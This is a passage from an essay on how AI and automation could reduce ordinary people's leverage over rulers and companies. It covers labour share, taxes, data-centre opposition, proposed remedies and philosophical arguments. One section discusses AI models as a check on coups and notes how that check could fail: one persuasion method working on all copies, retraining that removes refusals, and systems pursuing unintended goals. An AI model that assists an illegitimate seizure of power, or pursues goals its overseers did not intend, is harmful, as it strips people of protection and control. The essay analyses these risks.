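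In this example, overall acceptance rises from 60% to 90% although the decisions are no better. An official who judged policies by the absence of protest would think the government had improved. The figures are invented, but the change would be in the same direction whenever powerlessness raises acceptance of bad decisions much more than acceptance of good ones.

Researchers can learn more from acceptance when people have something to gain by refusing. *Take It or Leave It for Something Better* (Nelissen et al., 2009) notes that a responder who accepts an equal split may simply be resigned to it as the best available offer. In the paper's games, turning down an equal split could bring the responder more money, and a substantial proportion still accepted it. That is much better evidence that people approved of equality. A government could likewise let people choose another provider, opt out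 of a scheme or vote it down without punishment, and count how many do.

Adapted acceptance also weakens the power-holder's motive for offering participation. In the first numerical example, participation raised the chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 0.8 and left the power-holder better off by 7. If people become resigned and accept with probability 0.7 even without participation, offering it raises that chance by only 0.1. If resistance is still as likely to succeed and would do as much damage, participation prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4. That is less than the 5 the power-holder gives up to offer it, so offering it now leaves the power-holder worse off by 1. People can therefore lose their say because they believe they are powerless, before their actual leverage has fallen.

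### From students to states

The players in most of these experiments are students dividing small sums. At Leiden, the students believed that their choices would determine their earnings, but the researchers paid everyone 10 guilders, about $4. Engel finds that students tend to give less in dictator games than older people do, so student samples may make people look more selfish than they are. But rulers are not a random sample of older people, because they have usually competed for power, and self-interested people may compete harder or more ruthlessly.

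*In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* reports an experiment in which people who gained the deciding role by cheating shared less than others, but made larger offers when the recipient could refuse. The power to refuse may therefore help recipients most when the decider is the kind of person most likely to seek power dishonestly. Most other experiments assign the role by chance, so they cannot show this effect.

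Higher stakes can make people less willing to refuse. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen and colleagues offered villagers in northeast India up to 20,000 rupees, a very large sum for them, and found that refusals of unfair offers became very rare as the stakes rose. A person who depends on a government payment for food and rent has much more to lose than a student playing for a few dollars, so games with small sums probably exaggerate how often that person would refuse on principle.

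Windfalls may encourage generosity. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, dictators ordinarily gave away about 27% of their tokens, but about 37% after good luck had doubled their budget. People who feel they earned their money give much less. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren had dictators earn the money by answering test questions, and when not even the experimenters could tell who gave what, about 95% gave nothing. The founders of an AI company are more likely to see their wealth as earned than as luck, while a ruler who lives on taxes from such companies might see that revenue either way.

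Anonymity makes the comparison with states harder. The encyclopaedia article *Ultimatum game* describes a 1995 experiment by Bolton and Zwick in which hiding players' choices from the experimenter raised the share of purely self-interested outcomes from 30% to 46%. Removing the responder's power to punish raised it to nearly 100%. Most dictator games produce less selfish results, so the figure depends heavily on the design, but in that experiment the power to punish mattered much more than being watched. Rulers act more publicly than players in a laboratory, and those who care about their reputation may behave better as a result. But most citizens are strangers to their ruler, and players in dictator games give more when they learn the recipient's surname.

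A ruler also decides for millions of people at once. In *Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses* (2022), Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel let a player take up to half of what 16 others had earned. More than half of the players took as much as they could, and almost nobody took nothing. Yet the same people were about as generous as usual in ultimatum and dictator games with a single partner. Someone who takes a little from each of many people can gain a lot while doing no individual much harm. This experiment deserves more weight than the average gift of 28% in predicting how governments behave.

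Some players do seem reluctant to take what others already have. In *Ethics in Economic Decision-Making*, a dissertation from Leiden University, people made their highest offers when they would have had to take the money from the recipient's own starting sum. The recipient's power did not change this effect. If the same reluctance applied to political rights, a government might hesitate to take away a vote that people already had, even if it would never have granted one. But the players who took money from 16 others were also taking what those people had earned, so this reluctance may weaken when there are many victims and the gain is large.

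Most of these games last for one decision or a single session. Offers in Gordon and Puurtinen's experiment stayed fairly steady over 20 rounds, which is some evidence that people with power do not quickly become greedier. But the proposers could not make refusal harder, whereas the leader in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model can do so by suppressing the freedoms people need to organise. The results may therefore make powerful people look more accommodating than they would be if they could choose how much leverage others had.

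## How much leverage people hold in 2026, and proposals to keep it

A whole population's leverage is harder to measure than a player's in an experiment, where the researcher sets it, but figures on pay, taxes, elections and blocked building projects give a rough idea. By late 2026 some people had lost leverage, mainly at work, but most of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear was still a forecast.

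### Work

In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.8% of the value of what businesses produced, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). This was the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. The average for the 2020s so far is about 55.6% (UA.News, *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*, 2026). The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 53.0%. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that this is also a record low, so the bureau had presumably revised the second-quarter figure upwards.

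AI may have had little to do with the fall in US workers' share of GDP. That share has been falling for decades as unions weakened and manufacturing moved abroad, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). The economist Paul Krugman expects the AI boom to lower it further without causing mass unemployment. Data centres take a lot of capital and employ few people, so investing in them instead of housing or factories reduces demand for labour and slows wage growth.

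The labour share is also an imperfect measure of leverage, because it reflects what workers are paid, not what employers would lose if workers went on strike. Suppose pay at a factory falls from 60% to 50% of the value of its output. A strike that closes the factory now costs the owner more, because the owner still loses all the output but saves less in wages. Workers lose leverage when the owner can keep producing without them.

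By that test, most American workers still had some leverage in late 2026. In September, 3.4 million quit their jobs, about twice as many as employers dismissed, which suggests many expected to find other work. But output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% in the third quarter while hours worked grew by only 0.1%, so businesses produced more with almost no extra labour.

The clearest losses are among young people. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites Stanford research that found AI was hurting early-career workers, but not experienced ones, in the occupations most exposed to it. In an August 2026 update, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

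Workers who can stop something valuable have still won limits on automation. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the US east and Gulf coasts for three days, and the six-year contract they later ratified bars fully automated equipment. Video-game performers went on strike for more than ten months, until June 2025, and won rules on the use of digital copies of their voices and movements. Contracts like these expire, and workers who have less leverage by then may not be able to renew the terms.

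Office workers may find it harder to organise. Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that AI eliminates their jobs before they see themselves as a group with shared interests.

Forecasts of how much workers will lose to AI vary widely. Analysts at Goldman Sachs think AI could displace 6–7% of jobs as it spreads through the economy, though it would also create new ones. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an article in *In These Times*, describes three scenarios that Anthropic published in 2026. In the most extreme, labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job. Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it is forecasting, and the article calls a financial crash more likely. Even in the extreme scenario, workers would receive almost half of national income and most knowledge workers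 would have jobs.

### Taxes

Governments in rich countries still get much of their money by taxing people's work. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about half of US federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and the corporate income tax about a tenth. Most individual income tax falls on pay, though some falls on investments.

Few people could withhold these taxes in protest, because employers deduct most of them from wages. The surest way to deny the government revenue would be to stop earning, so people's leverage as taxpayers depends largely on their leverage as workers.

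Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, the fall in labour's share from 60% to 45% in Anthropic's extreme scenario would lower the maximum revenue from taxing work from 46% to 37% of GDP. That is still more than all American taxes today, which are about a quarter of GDP, but raising it would take a tax rate of about 82%. If labour's share fell to 10%, the maximum would be below 10% of GDP, and the government would have to get most of its revenue from other sources.

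### Soldiers and police

No standard measure shows how far machines have replaced soldiers and police who could refuse orders. The war in Ukraine suggests that machines have changed how armies fight more than they have changed how many people armies need. Both sides use drones on a huge scale, but people operate most of them. Ukraine lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024, and Russia has paid volunteers large bonuses to enlist.

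Police also use machines mainly to watch people, and officers still make the arrests. In 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after public protests.

Soldiers could lose much of their leverage long before machines replaced all of them. Suppose a government has 10,000 soldiers and needs 1,000 to put down a protest, so at least 10% have to obey. If one operator could control enough machines to do the work of 100 soldiers, the government would need only ten operators to obey, equal to 0.1% of the original force. The operators could still refuse, but choosing ten loyal people would be much easier than choosing a thousand.

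### Local opposition to data centres

Data centres give ordinary people some of their clearest leverage over AI companies. A data centre needs land, water, electricity and usually a permit, so residents can obstruct it even if the company employs none of them.

Data Center Watch, Heatmap Pro and Relae track how often local opponents of data centres succeed. Data Center Watch's figures appear in Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Heatmap Pro's appear in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). McLaren reports Relae's figures in *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

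| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
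| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The totals for the third quarter differ by a factor of two, partly because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost. They also overstate the damage to companies, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a company that cancels one can spend the money elsewhere. Forecasts put the largest technology companies' spending on data centres and AI in 2026 at more than $800 billion.

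According to Heatmap Pro, about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. If opposition caused all of these cancellations, resistance succeeded far more often than the 17% of the time needed for participation to break even in the earlier example. But developers also cancel projects because they lack electricity, money or customers, and residents may fight hardest where they expect to win.

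State governments have acted too. On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they completed an audit, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of these requests came from data centres. Regulators had to find out who owned and financed each project, how much power and water it would use, and how it would protect its neighbours.

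Public anger may explain only part of the pause, because the grid could not have supplied every project anyway. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the grid operator had already planned to audit several of the projects. Data centres that generate all their own power may be exempt, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

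### Elections and courts

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the limits were narrow, such as a cap of 25 megawatts or a pause of 180 days. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), a campaign group estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much lower, the companies' money did not decide these votes. Money may have more influence when an issue does not affect people's electricity bills or neighbourhoods.

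Abbott lost the same election to Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the issue contributed to his defeat. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It also cites a poll in which Wisconsin voters ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

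Courts can help either residents or developers. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that state law often protects projects that already have approval, and that developers have begun suing communities that oppose them. Saline, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data centre, but the developer sued, the township settled, and construction began. Residents therefore have the most leverage before a project wins approval. Restrictions on new data centres can also help the owners of existing ones, who face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

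Some local limits are hard for local politicians to remove. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on data centres using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day and can be reversed only by another public vote. But state legislatures can usually override local rules on land use. Local opposition also gives people more influence over where companies build than over what those companies do with AI.

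In much of the world, votes were losing power before AI could replace many workers. The V-Dem Project, which measures democracy, estimates that 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic, according to an interview with Kaire.

### Staff of AI companies

AI researchers have more leverage than most workers because few people can replace them. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within five days. The employees also had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares, so they may not have been acting on the public's behalf.

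Concessions that employees win may not last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

In July 2026, staff of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". A letter can alert the public and regulators, but executives have less reason to concede if they do not expect the signatories to stop work or quit. Staff may also lose leverage sooner than many other workers. Natali quotes an experienced software engineer who no longer really writes code and calls himself "an AI manager". If AI systems also took over AI research, resignations would do companies less harm.

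### Taxing AI while votes still count

People could use the leverage they have now to win laws that might help them later. Irwin and colleagues recommend research on a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, and AI companies already charge for them. At a rate of 10%, a company would pay the government $10 for every $100 it charged for tokens. The tax would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

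Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax while they still have reasons to look after their people. But a government that no longer needed its people would still want money, so it would probably keep the tax and stop spending the revenue on them. The Kyunghyang Shinmun column describes a proposal from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar to tax AI instead of labour and spend the money on health insurance and training for people who lose their jobs to AI. This proposal has the same weakness, because a later Congress could keep the tax and cancel the insurance.

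Taxes on AI could reduce people's leverage, because a government that raised more from AI would depend less on taxing work. Voters would need to secure control over how the revenue is spent as well as over the tax.

The token tax might also do little to slow automation. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to produce other goods and services, because taxing it could discourage investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would stop paying payroll tax on their wages and might pay no token tax on the AI. Irwin and colleagues also suggest collecting the tax only once AI profits are very large, which would give opponents more time to repeal it.

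The tax would also be hard to enforce, because companies could under-report tokens or run their own models out of auditors' sight. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable checks would currently require access to the models' inner workings, which companies want to keep secret. Foreign governments might force a country to drop the tax. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together.

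### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies would pay in shares, which a public fund would hold for the American people.

According to In These Times, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in late 2026. Half of that is $750 billion, or about $2,200 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% annually, each person would receive about $88 a year from its half of Anthropic. The payments would become large enough to live on only if AI companies grew enormously, and by then people might have little leverage left to defend the payments.

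Shares can also carry votes, so the fund could give the public some control over how companies use AI. But officials would probably cast those votes, so a would-be autocrat who won control of the government would gain influence over the leading AI companies as well as the army. Congress could also sell the shares or stop the payments by passing an ordinary law. A constitutional amendment would offer more protection, but Alaska's experience suggests it is easier to protect the savings than the yearly payments.

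Natali argues that displaced workers should themselves own part of the capital that replaced them. A government would find it harder to take shares from millions of owners than to cancel a payment, because courts, banks and company registries would have to cooperate. But owners can sell their shares. In the early 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold their vouchers cheaply to investors. A ban on selling would prevent this, but a later government could lift it.

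### Keeping people productive

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, do not expect political institutions alone to protect people whom governments and companies no longer need. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, so that more people have time to acquire money, knowledge and businesses of their own. Once few people can still compete with AI, people would earn a living by owning and directing AI systems. Drago and Laine compare this to the personal computer, which spread computing power beyond large organisations.

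The plan would preserve people's leverage, at least for a time, but it conflicts with the paper's account of how companies behave. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A company that kept the employee would lose business to competitors. A government could subsidise human work or require companies to use it, but companies would then employ people only because of the law, and a later government could repeal it.

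Drago and Laine also want to protect society against AI-enabled attacks, for example by making software more secure. They hope this would give governments less reason to centralise control of AI. But the same protections would make it harder for people to sabotage an oppressive government's systems, which is one of the few kinds of leverage that might survive automation.

If many people had capable AI on their own computers, a government could not take it away just by changing a law. It would have to seize or disable the machines, or cut off their power. This protection would depend on small systems remaining useful compared with those in large data centres, which may not happen.

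Economic independence does not always protect people from autocrats either. Kaire finds that human rights abuses rose in about half of autocracies after they opened their economies. He argues that leaders repressed outsiders to reassure party officials and officers, who feared new rivals. Spreading AI widely might provoke a similar response.

### AI systems that refuse

Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to replace some of the protection that comes from people's ability to refuse orders. In January 2026 the company published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request.

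Claude would have to judge which attempts to gain power are illegitimate. Anthropic asks it to consider whether the people seeking power are using a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. A model could make a serious mistake either by helping with a coup that looked lawful or by refusing to help an elected government stop one.

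Copies of one model may also be a weaker check than separate people. Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 officials, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. Twenty copies of the same model might all respond alike, so if one had a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey would also be 90%. To match the officials, the model would have to refuse about 88% of the time. Training might achieve that, but anyone who found a way to persuade one copy could use it on all of them.

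Anthropic could also retrain Claude to obey. Under the constitution, Claude may decline a task but should not resist legitimate correction or retraining, because Anthropic cannot yet be sure its training has given Claude good values. This makes training mistakes easier to fix, but it also means that whoever controls the training could remove the refusal. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and a government could use another developer's model that was not trained to refuse.

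A law could require every AI system a government uses to refuse unlawful orders, and could authorize independent auditors to test whether the systems comply. A ruler who wanted to get around the law would need lawmakers to repeal it or courts to ignore violations, and then engineers to retrain the systems. Any of these people could refuse, unless AI had replaced them too.

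## Reasons to seek acceptance that do not depend on leverage

In *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind to resist or to make anyone regret mistreating them. He thinks that the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not owe them justice and they could have no rights or property.

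If Hume is right, people who lost all their leverage could hope for kindness but could not claim anything as their due. A ruler would then need reasons to seek their acceptance other than what they could do to him. Several such reasons exist, but some would let an outsider judge the ruler without giving him a motive to change. Some reasons concern outcomes, meaning how well people's lives go, while others concern agency, meaning people's part in directing their own lives. Anyone who gives agency no value of its own can use only the reasons about outcomes.

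### Hume's weak creatures

Hume thinks justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, owes its whole value to its usefulness. He tests this by imagining different circumstances. Nobody would need property if nature gave everyone more than they could want, or promises if people cared about others as much as themselves. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever keeps them afloat, whoever owns it. In each case the duty of justice ends when the rules stop being useful. He treats creatures too weak to resist in the same way, because the strong suffer no inconvenience from ignoring their claims.

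But rules that protected the creatures would be very useful to them. Hume says justice serves the public, yet here he counts only the convenience of the strong. *Hume on Resentment* explains that he limits society to rough equals, whose interests shape its rules. The creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their position, but they are outside that society, so its rules are not for their benefit. The compliance argument involves the same choice about whose interests count, since a burden can matter because it falls on the ruler or because it falls on anyone.

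One of Hume's own examples gives reason to doubt that kindness would be enough. He writes that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine they were dealing with creatures too weak to resist, and that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Native Americans were thus denied even gentle treatment, the only protection Hume had left the weak.

Hume is more hopeful about women. He writes that many nations denied them property and that men, acting together, were strong enough to keep it that way, but that women could usually win over individual men and break up the alliance. Personal ties might also protect some people from those who control AI, though few people would have such ties.

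AI might bring something close to the abundance Hume described. That could make rules about property less important, but not rules about power, because two groups cannot both have the final say.

### Justice as a bargain

Contractarians think moral rules are the ones that self-interested people would agree to because everyone gains from them. The best-known modern version is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* points out that people can take part in the agreement only if they can add to what the group produces, or at least threaten to disrupt it. Critics object that this leaves out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Gauthier accepted much of this and wrote that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

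The rule he proposed in 2013 shows how people could drop out gradually. It divides each party's gain from cooperating by the most that party could have gained. The fair outcome is the one that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible.

Suppose a ruler can produce 60 alone, the people can produce 20 alone, and together they can produce 140. Cooperation adds 60, which is also the most that either side could gain. The rule therefore gives each side 30 more than it could produce alone, so the ruler gets 90 and the people get 50.

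| Ruler alone | People alone | Together | Ruler's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 140 | 90 | 50 |
| 100 | 20 | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| 120 | 20 | 140 | 120 | 20 |

As machines raise what the ruler can produce alone, the gains to be divided shrink, and by the last row there are none. The rule divides the gains equally throughout, but the people's share still falls to what they could produce without the ruler.

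Gauthier also holds that nobody may make himself better off by making others worse off, which seems to forbid the ruler from taking the people's 20 as well. But he defends this limit as a condition of stable cooperation, and a ruler who gains nothing by cooperating does not have that reason to respect it.

Some contractarians have tried to include people who cannot contribute. Lawrence Becker suggests that everyone might agree to insurance that guarantees decent care for disabled people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who know they are healthy would not want to pay as much as others. Insurance against losing one's job to AI has the same problem, since the owners of AI companies already know they are unlikely to need it.

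Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on others can contribute trust, which makes agreements easier to enforce. That benefit would be of little use to a ruler with machine police.

Andrew Cohen's proposal relies on other people to bargain for the powerless. In one example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog. Enslaved people and disabled children gained protection partly through allies like Bob, but this works only while such allies still have something to offer.

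In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum rejects the idea that justice rests on a bargain. She argues that contract theorists confuse the people who choose the rules with the people the rules are for, and that the rules should not exclude people from protection because they cannot negotiate. She begins with what a person needs to live with dignity, including health, safety and a chance to take part in politics, and holds that everyone is entitled to these whether or not they are productive.

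Brian Barry makes a different objection to Hume in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He argues that people need justice most when others have far more power than they do, so it would be strange if it stopped applying then. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), Barry adds that terms based on bargaining power are only a truce, which the stronger side has reason to break as soon as the balance shifts. He would replace them with principles that nobody seeking fair terms could reasonably reject. People without leverage can still reasonably reject a principle, because the test depends on their reasons, not on the damage they could do.

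Nussbaum's and Barry's replies would not persuade a selfish ruler, because they assume some concern for justice from the start. Gauthier was trying to show that even someone who cared only about himself had reason to be moral. Nussbaum and Barry do give good reason to think that powerless people can have claims. The remaining question is whether those claims include a say in decisions.

### Unhappiness under an order one rejects

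People may be unhappy living under rules they reject, even if the rules work well. That unhappiness is a loss of welfare, so it is an outcome-based reason to seek their acceptance. The reason would still apply if they lost all leverage, because people who cannot retaliate can still be miserable.

Economists use the term "procedural utility" for what people gain from how a decision is made, apart from its result. The best-known evidence comes from Switzerland, whose 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a public vote on laws or spending. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (1999) scored each canton from 1 to 6 for these rights and compared the scores with a 1992 survey of more than 6,000 residents. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life out of 10, and 29% chose 10, "completely satisfied".

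Frey and Stutzer found that, after allowing for differences such as age, income and employment, each extra point on the index raised the share of people who were completely satisfied by 2.8 percentage points. People in Basel Land (which scored 5.69) were therefore about 11 points more likely to be completely satisfied than people in Geneva (1.75). Being unemployed, by comparison, lowered the chance by 21 points.

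Citizens might be happier because direct democracy leads to better policies, rather than because they enjoy having a say. To separate these explanations, Frey and Stutzer looked at foreigners, who live under the same policies but generally cannot vote. An extra point on the index raised the share of completely satisfied people by 3.4 percentage points among Swiss citizens and by 1.0 among foreigners. If both groups benefit equally from better policies, about 70% of the citizens' gain comes from being able to take part.

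That estimate is weak because the survey included only 743 foreigners and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant by the paper's standard. Foreigners may also benefit less from the policies, since voters have their own interests in mind when choosing them.

The other difficulty is language, because German-speaking cantons tend to have more direct democracy than French-speaking ones, and their people report being happier. Frey and Stutzer still found an effect after allowing for each canton's main language. But Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and found no robust link once they took language into account, and no effect within language groups.

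Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011) reached a similar result in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, using a 2006 survey of 5,565 people. Direct democracy had no substantial positive effect on life satisfaction in any of their 12 statistical models, which controlled for different combinations of language, religion and cantonal finances. They also found a correlation of 0.82 between a canton's democratic rights and its linguistic culture, which makes the effects of the two very hard to separate with only 26 cantons.

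Frequent votes seemed to make people somewhat more satisfied with democracy. Their satisfaction was about 0.4 or 0.5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, with twelve cantonal votes a year than with one. But people who were satisfied with democracy were only slightly more likely to be satisfied with their lives.

The later studies leave little reason to think that direct democracy makes people much happier. They are weaker evidence about people who reject a whole political order, because even citizens of Geneva elect their government and can vote on many issues. A person with no say at all might suffer much more, or might get used to it.

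Even a large loss of welfare would influence only a ruler who cares about it. The ruler in the formal models who cares slightly about welfare might hold hearings to make people feel better, but probably would not give up control.

### Manufactured contentment

A ruler who wants people to be happy under his rule can change the rules or change what people think of them. He might use schools, the media and AI companions to persuade people that they are lucky to have no decisions to make. If rejection of a political order is bad only because it makes people unhappy, persuading them in this way would solve the problem as well as giving them a vote would.

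Someone who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter has to accept this. Others can reply that a good life requires more than feeling good. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He expects many people to refuse a lifetime in it because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. But someone could agree with Nozick and value real friendships and achievements without caring about having a say in government. The thought experiment is therefore a better argument against deceiving people than against ruling them without their participation.

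The Swiss research gives a mild example of contentment among people without a vote. Foreigners rated Swiss democracy almost half a point higher than citizens did, although they were less satisfied with their own lives. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter suggest that foreigners have a simpler and more flattering picture of the system because they do not take part in it. Although nobody deliberately produced this contentment, it is still a poor guide to how well the system treats them.

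Manufactured contentment is also a problem even for someone who cares only about outcomes, because people who have learned to be content with everything will not report what is going wrong.

### Objections as information

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argues that no substantial famine has ever happened in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He contrasts India, which has had no such famine since independence in 1947, with China, where famine killed tens of millions of people between 1958 and 1961. Chinese officials competed to report huge harvests, and newspapers could not contradict them. At the height of the famine, the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

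China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao Zedong in 1959. Mao dismissed him, and other officials learned to keep quiet. In 1962 Mao told a meeting of officials that without democracy, leaders could not know what was happening below them. A dictator could therefore see the value of honest objections even after punishing people for making them.

Sen gives two explanations for his finding, and only the first would still apply if people lost their leverage. Free newspapers and opposition parties tell a government that people are starving. They also threaten its hold on power if it does nothing, but a government that nobody could remove would not face that threat. China exported grain during the famine, which suggests that ignorance was not the only problem.

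Democracies can overlook slower disasters too. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculate that, because India's death rate in ordinary years was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine caused. Hunger and disease that continue year after year get less news coverage than a famine, so a right to complain does not guarantee that anyone will act.

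AI could provide some of this information in other ways. Satellites can estimate harvests, and medical records can reveal malnutrition before anyone protests. An objection is harder to observe when people have no way to act on it. If a government moves a village into better housing and the villagers hate living far from their relatives, they will stay in the new houses because they have nowhere else to go. To learn this, someone has to ask them, and they have to feel safe enough to answer honestly.

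In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explains why people may not voice their objections. He calls it "preference falsification" when people hide what they want because of social or political pressure. In his account, each person will object openly only when enough others do, and how many is enough varies from person to person.

Suppose ten people all dislike a government. One will object whatever the others do. The other nine will join only after 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10 people have objected. The first person objects, and nobody follows. Now suppose one of the people who was waiting for two objectors becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She joins, which makes two objectors and brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are objecting. The government sees opposition rise from 10% to 90%, although people dislike it no more than before.

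Kuran applied this idea to the revolutions of 1989. He cited a survey of East Germans, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% said the revolution had completely surprised them. Citizens had hidden their opinions from one another as well as from the government.

Losing leverage could make people either more or less honest. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow has less to fear from criticism, so he could more safely let people speak freely. But his subjects may see no point in complaining, and lower officials would still have reason to punish anyone who exposed their failures, as Chinese officials did. The laboratory evidence that people adapt to decisions they cannot change suggests that some would stop noticing problems.

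A ruler who wants to treat people well has a strong reason to encourage objections, even from people who have no leverage, because he will make mistakes and the people who suffer from them are often the first to know. A selfish ruler needs to hear only about mistakes that harm him. In the past, he eventually lost taxes and soldiers when farmers went hungry. If machines supplied both, he could ignore the farmers' hunger without harming himself.

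### Protection against later rulers

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people's interests are secure only if they can stand up for them. A good ruler may become cruel, lose power to a rival or leave it to a worse successor. An automated system could change too, if its owners retrained it or if it began to pursue goals they had not intended.

Even a small yearly risk becomes serious over time. Suppose a good government has a 2% chance of turning bad each year and would never recover if it did. The chance that it is still good after 50 years is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

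The people might still prefer to trust it for a while. Suppose their lives are worth 100 a year under a good ruler, 20 under a bad one, and 80 under a democracy that makes more mistakes than the good ruler but never turns bad. Rule without a vote is better on average while the chance that the ruler is still good exceeds 75%. That is true for the first 14 years, and democracy is better after that. If democracies can also turn bad, democracy's advantage shrinks or comes later.

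This reason concerns outcomes, and it should appeal most to a ruler who cares about people now and doubts his successors. But the protection works only if people can remove a bad ruler or stop him from acting. Accepting today's ruler does nothing to restrain the next one, and neither does a vote he can safely ignore. The argument therefore fails once people have lost all leverage, but it is a reason to prevent that loss by giving them powers that later rulers would find hard to take away.

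### Acceptance produced by power

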